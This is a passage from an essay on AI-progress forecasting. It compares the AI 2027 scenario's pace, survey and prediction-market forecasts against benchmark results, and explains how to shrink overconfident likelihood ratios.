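Cotra drew a more cautious conclusion from a similar result. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten tasks that Cotra had given either an 80% or a 20% chance of being done by AI by the end of the year. By August, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was nowhere near able to organise a wedding. Overall, milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than Cotra had predicted. She still declined to raise her probability of extreme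 milestones mechanically, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. The same objection applies to the pace of *AI 2027*, since people can grade only its measurable predictions.

By November the measurements had spread out even further. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. It had reached the scenario's 24-month level in 19 months, about 1.26 times the scenario's pace. Eleven days later, Naam found that the scenario's 80% time horizons were more than 110 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and Google.

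*AI 2027* describes one path, not a distribution over paths, so even an undisputed pace does not give a likelihood ratio. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team thought 2027 was close to the most likely year but that many of the details were individually unlikely. A path made of the most likely event at every step wouldn't be typical either. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, that path never includes it, but there is a 63% chance that it happens at least once in 33 months.

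To get a ratio, a forecaster needs to know what pace to expect in early and late runs. Suppose, for illustration, that early runs have an average pace of 0.9 and late runs 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The February grading's preferred figure for pace, 0.65, then favours late arrival by 2.1 to 1, while its median over individual predictions, 0.84, favours early arrival by 2 to 1. The choice of average would therefore change which arrival time the evidence favours.

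### What forecasting surveys add

Surveys are closer to what a likelihood requires, because respondents predict a value for a fixed date and often give a range. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey of 421 people, some of whom gave 80% intervals.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
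|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

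About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the result, which is close to 80%. But there were only seven results, and a different year could have produced a very different percentage. The accuracy of the FrontierMath median was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% too low, and those made after it had a median about 10% too high.

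Accurate benchmark forecasts don't by themselves show that a forecaster's date for human-level AI is right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that these forecasters had a median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence and were about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that 2030 is on track. But Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the scores of those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group had made more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but people can also expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to when it will arrive. For them, good benchmark results have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

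For 2026, forecasters can compare a model with a full distribution. In April, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a prediction market, gave these probabilities:

| Highest ECI score in 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 165 | 10% |
| 165–170 | 18% |
| 170–175 | 28% |
| 175–180 | 26% |
| 180 or more | 19% |

The median was about 174, the score Claude Fable 5.2 got in November. Cotra had forecast 169 in January on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

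To use the market as a check, a modeller sorts the model's runs into the market's ranges. Suppose the runs centre on 169 with a standard deviation of 2 points (invented numbers). The model gives 31% to the range from 170 to 175, so it and the market would score about the same on a final record of 174. But the model gives only 0.1% to the range from 175 to 180. If the year ends with a record of 176, the market will have given the correct range about 190 times the probability that the model did. The modeller can see this difference before the result is known. Unless there is a good reason for the model's distribution to be so much narrower than the market's, it should be wider.

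The same check works for growth rates. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave 18% to a doubling time below three months and 5% to one above seven months. A model that includes only four-month and seven-month doubling times leaves out the possibility of one below three months.

Crowds can be wrong too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours.

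The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months, at which the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, but it seems more likely that many of them answered the two questions separately. A model calculates both answers from one growth rate, so its answers can't conflict in this way.

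### Shrinking an overconfident ratio

If a model's distributions have been too narrow, its likelihood ratios are usually too extreme. The forecaster can widen the distributions and recalculate, or raise each ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a ratio of 5 becomes √5 ≈ 2.2, and a ratio of 0.2 becomes about 0.45.

For two normal distributions of equal width, the two methods are the same:

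exp(d²/2s²)^w = exp(d²/(2 × s²/w))

Raising the ratio to the power *w* therefore has the same effect as dividing the variance by *w*. A power of one half multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.4, and a power of one quarter doubles it.

Widening the standard deviation and raising the ratio to a power give different results for yes-or-no observations. In the earlier ECI example, a score of at least 172 favoured fast growth by 3.7 to 1. Widening the standard deviation by a factor of 1.4 lowers the ratio to 2.6, while raising the ratio to the power of one half lowers it to 1.9. Widening is better when the forecaster has the model, because it produces proper probabilities that someone can score later. Raising the ratio to a power is a convenient substitute when the model's builder has published only the ratio.

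The most defensible source for the power is the model's own record. The calculation divides each past error by the standard deviation that the model predicted, squares the results and averages them. For a well-calibrated model, the average is about 1. If five predictions missed by 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.1 standard deviations, the average is 2.0, which suggests a power of 1/2.0, or one half.

Five results are too few to determine the power precisely. Even if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the 95% range for the true average runs from 0.8 to 12. At 0.8 the ratio of 5 needs no shrinking, while at 12 it shrinks to 1.1. A forecaster with so short a record should say that they are choosing the power mostly by judgement.

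Shared errors can also justify a power. If *n* observations have equal errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, and someone has multiplied their ratios as if they were independent, the right correction for results that all land on one prediction is:

w = 1/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With four systems and a correlation of 0.5, the power is 0.4, and raising the earlier table's ratio of 25 to that power gives the correct value of 3.6. If a forecaster's runs already include the shared error, applying this correction as well would count that error twice.

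Whatever the source of the power, the forecaster should set it before seeing the new result and use the same one for good and bad news. Otherwise the forecaster could adjust it to ignore unwelcome evidence.

Neither method corrects a bias. In December 2024, Cotra forecast that the AI companies' annualised revenue would reach $17 billion by the end of 2025, which was almost as far below the real figure as the survey's median. If a model keeps missing in the same direction, its builder should move the centre of the distribution. Raising a ratio to a positive power also can't fix one that is on the wrong side of 1. In the small model of growth and the compute threshold, a correlation between the two changed the ratio from 2.2 to 0.8, but 2.2 raised to any positive power is still above 1.
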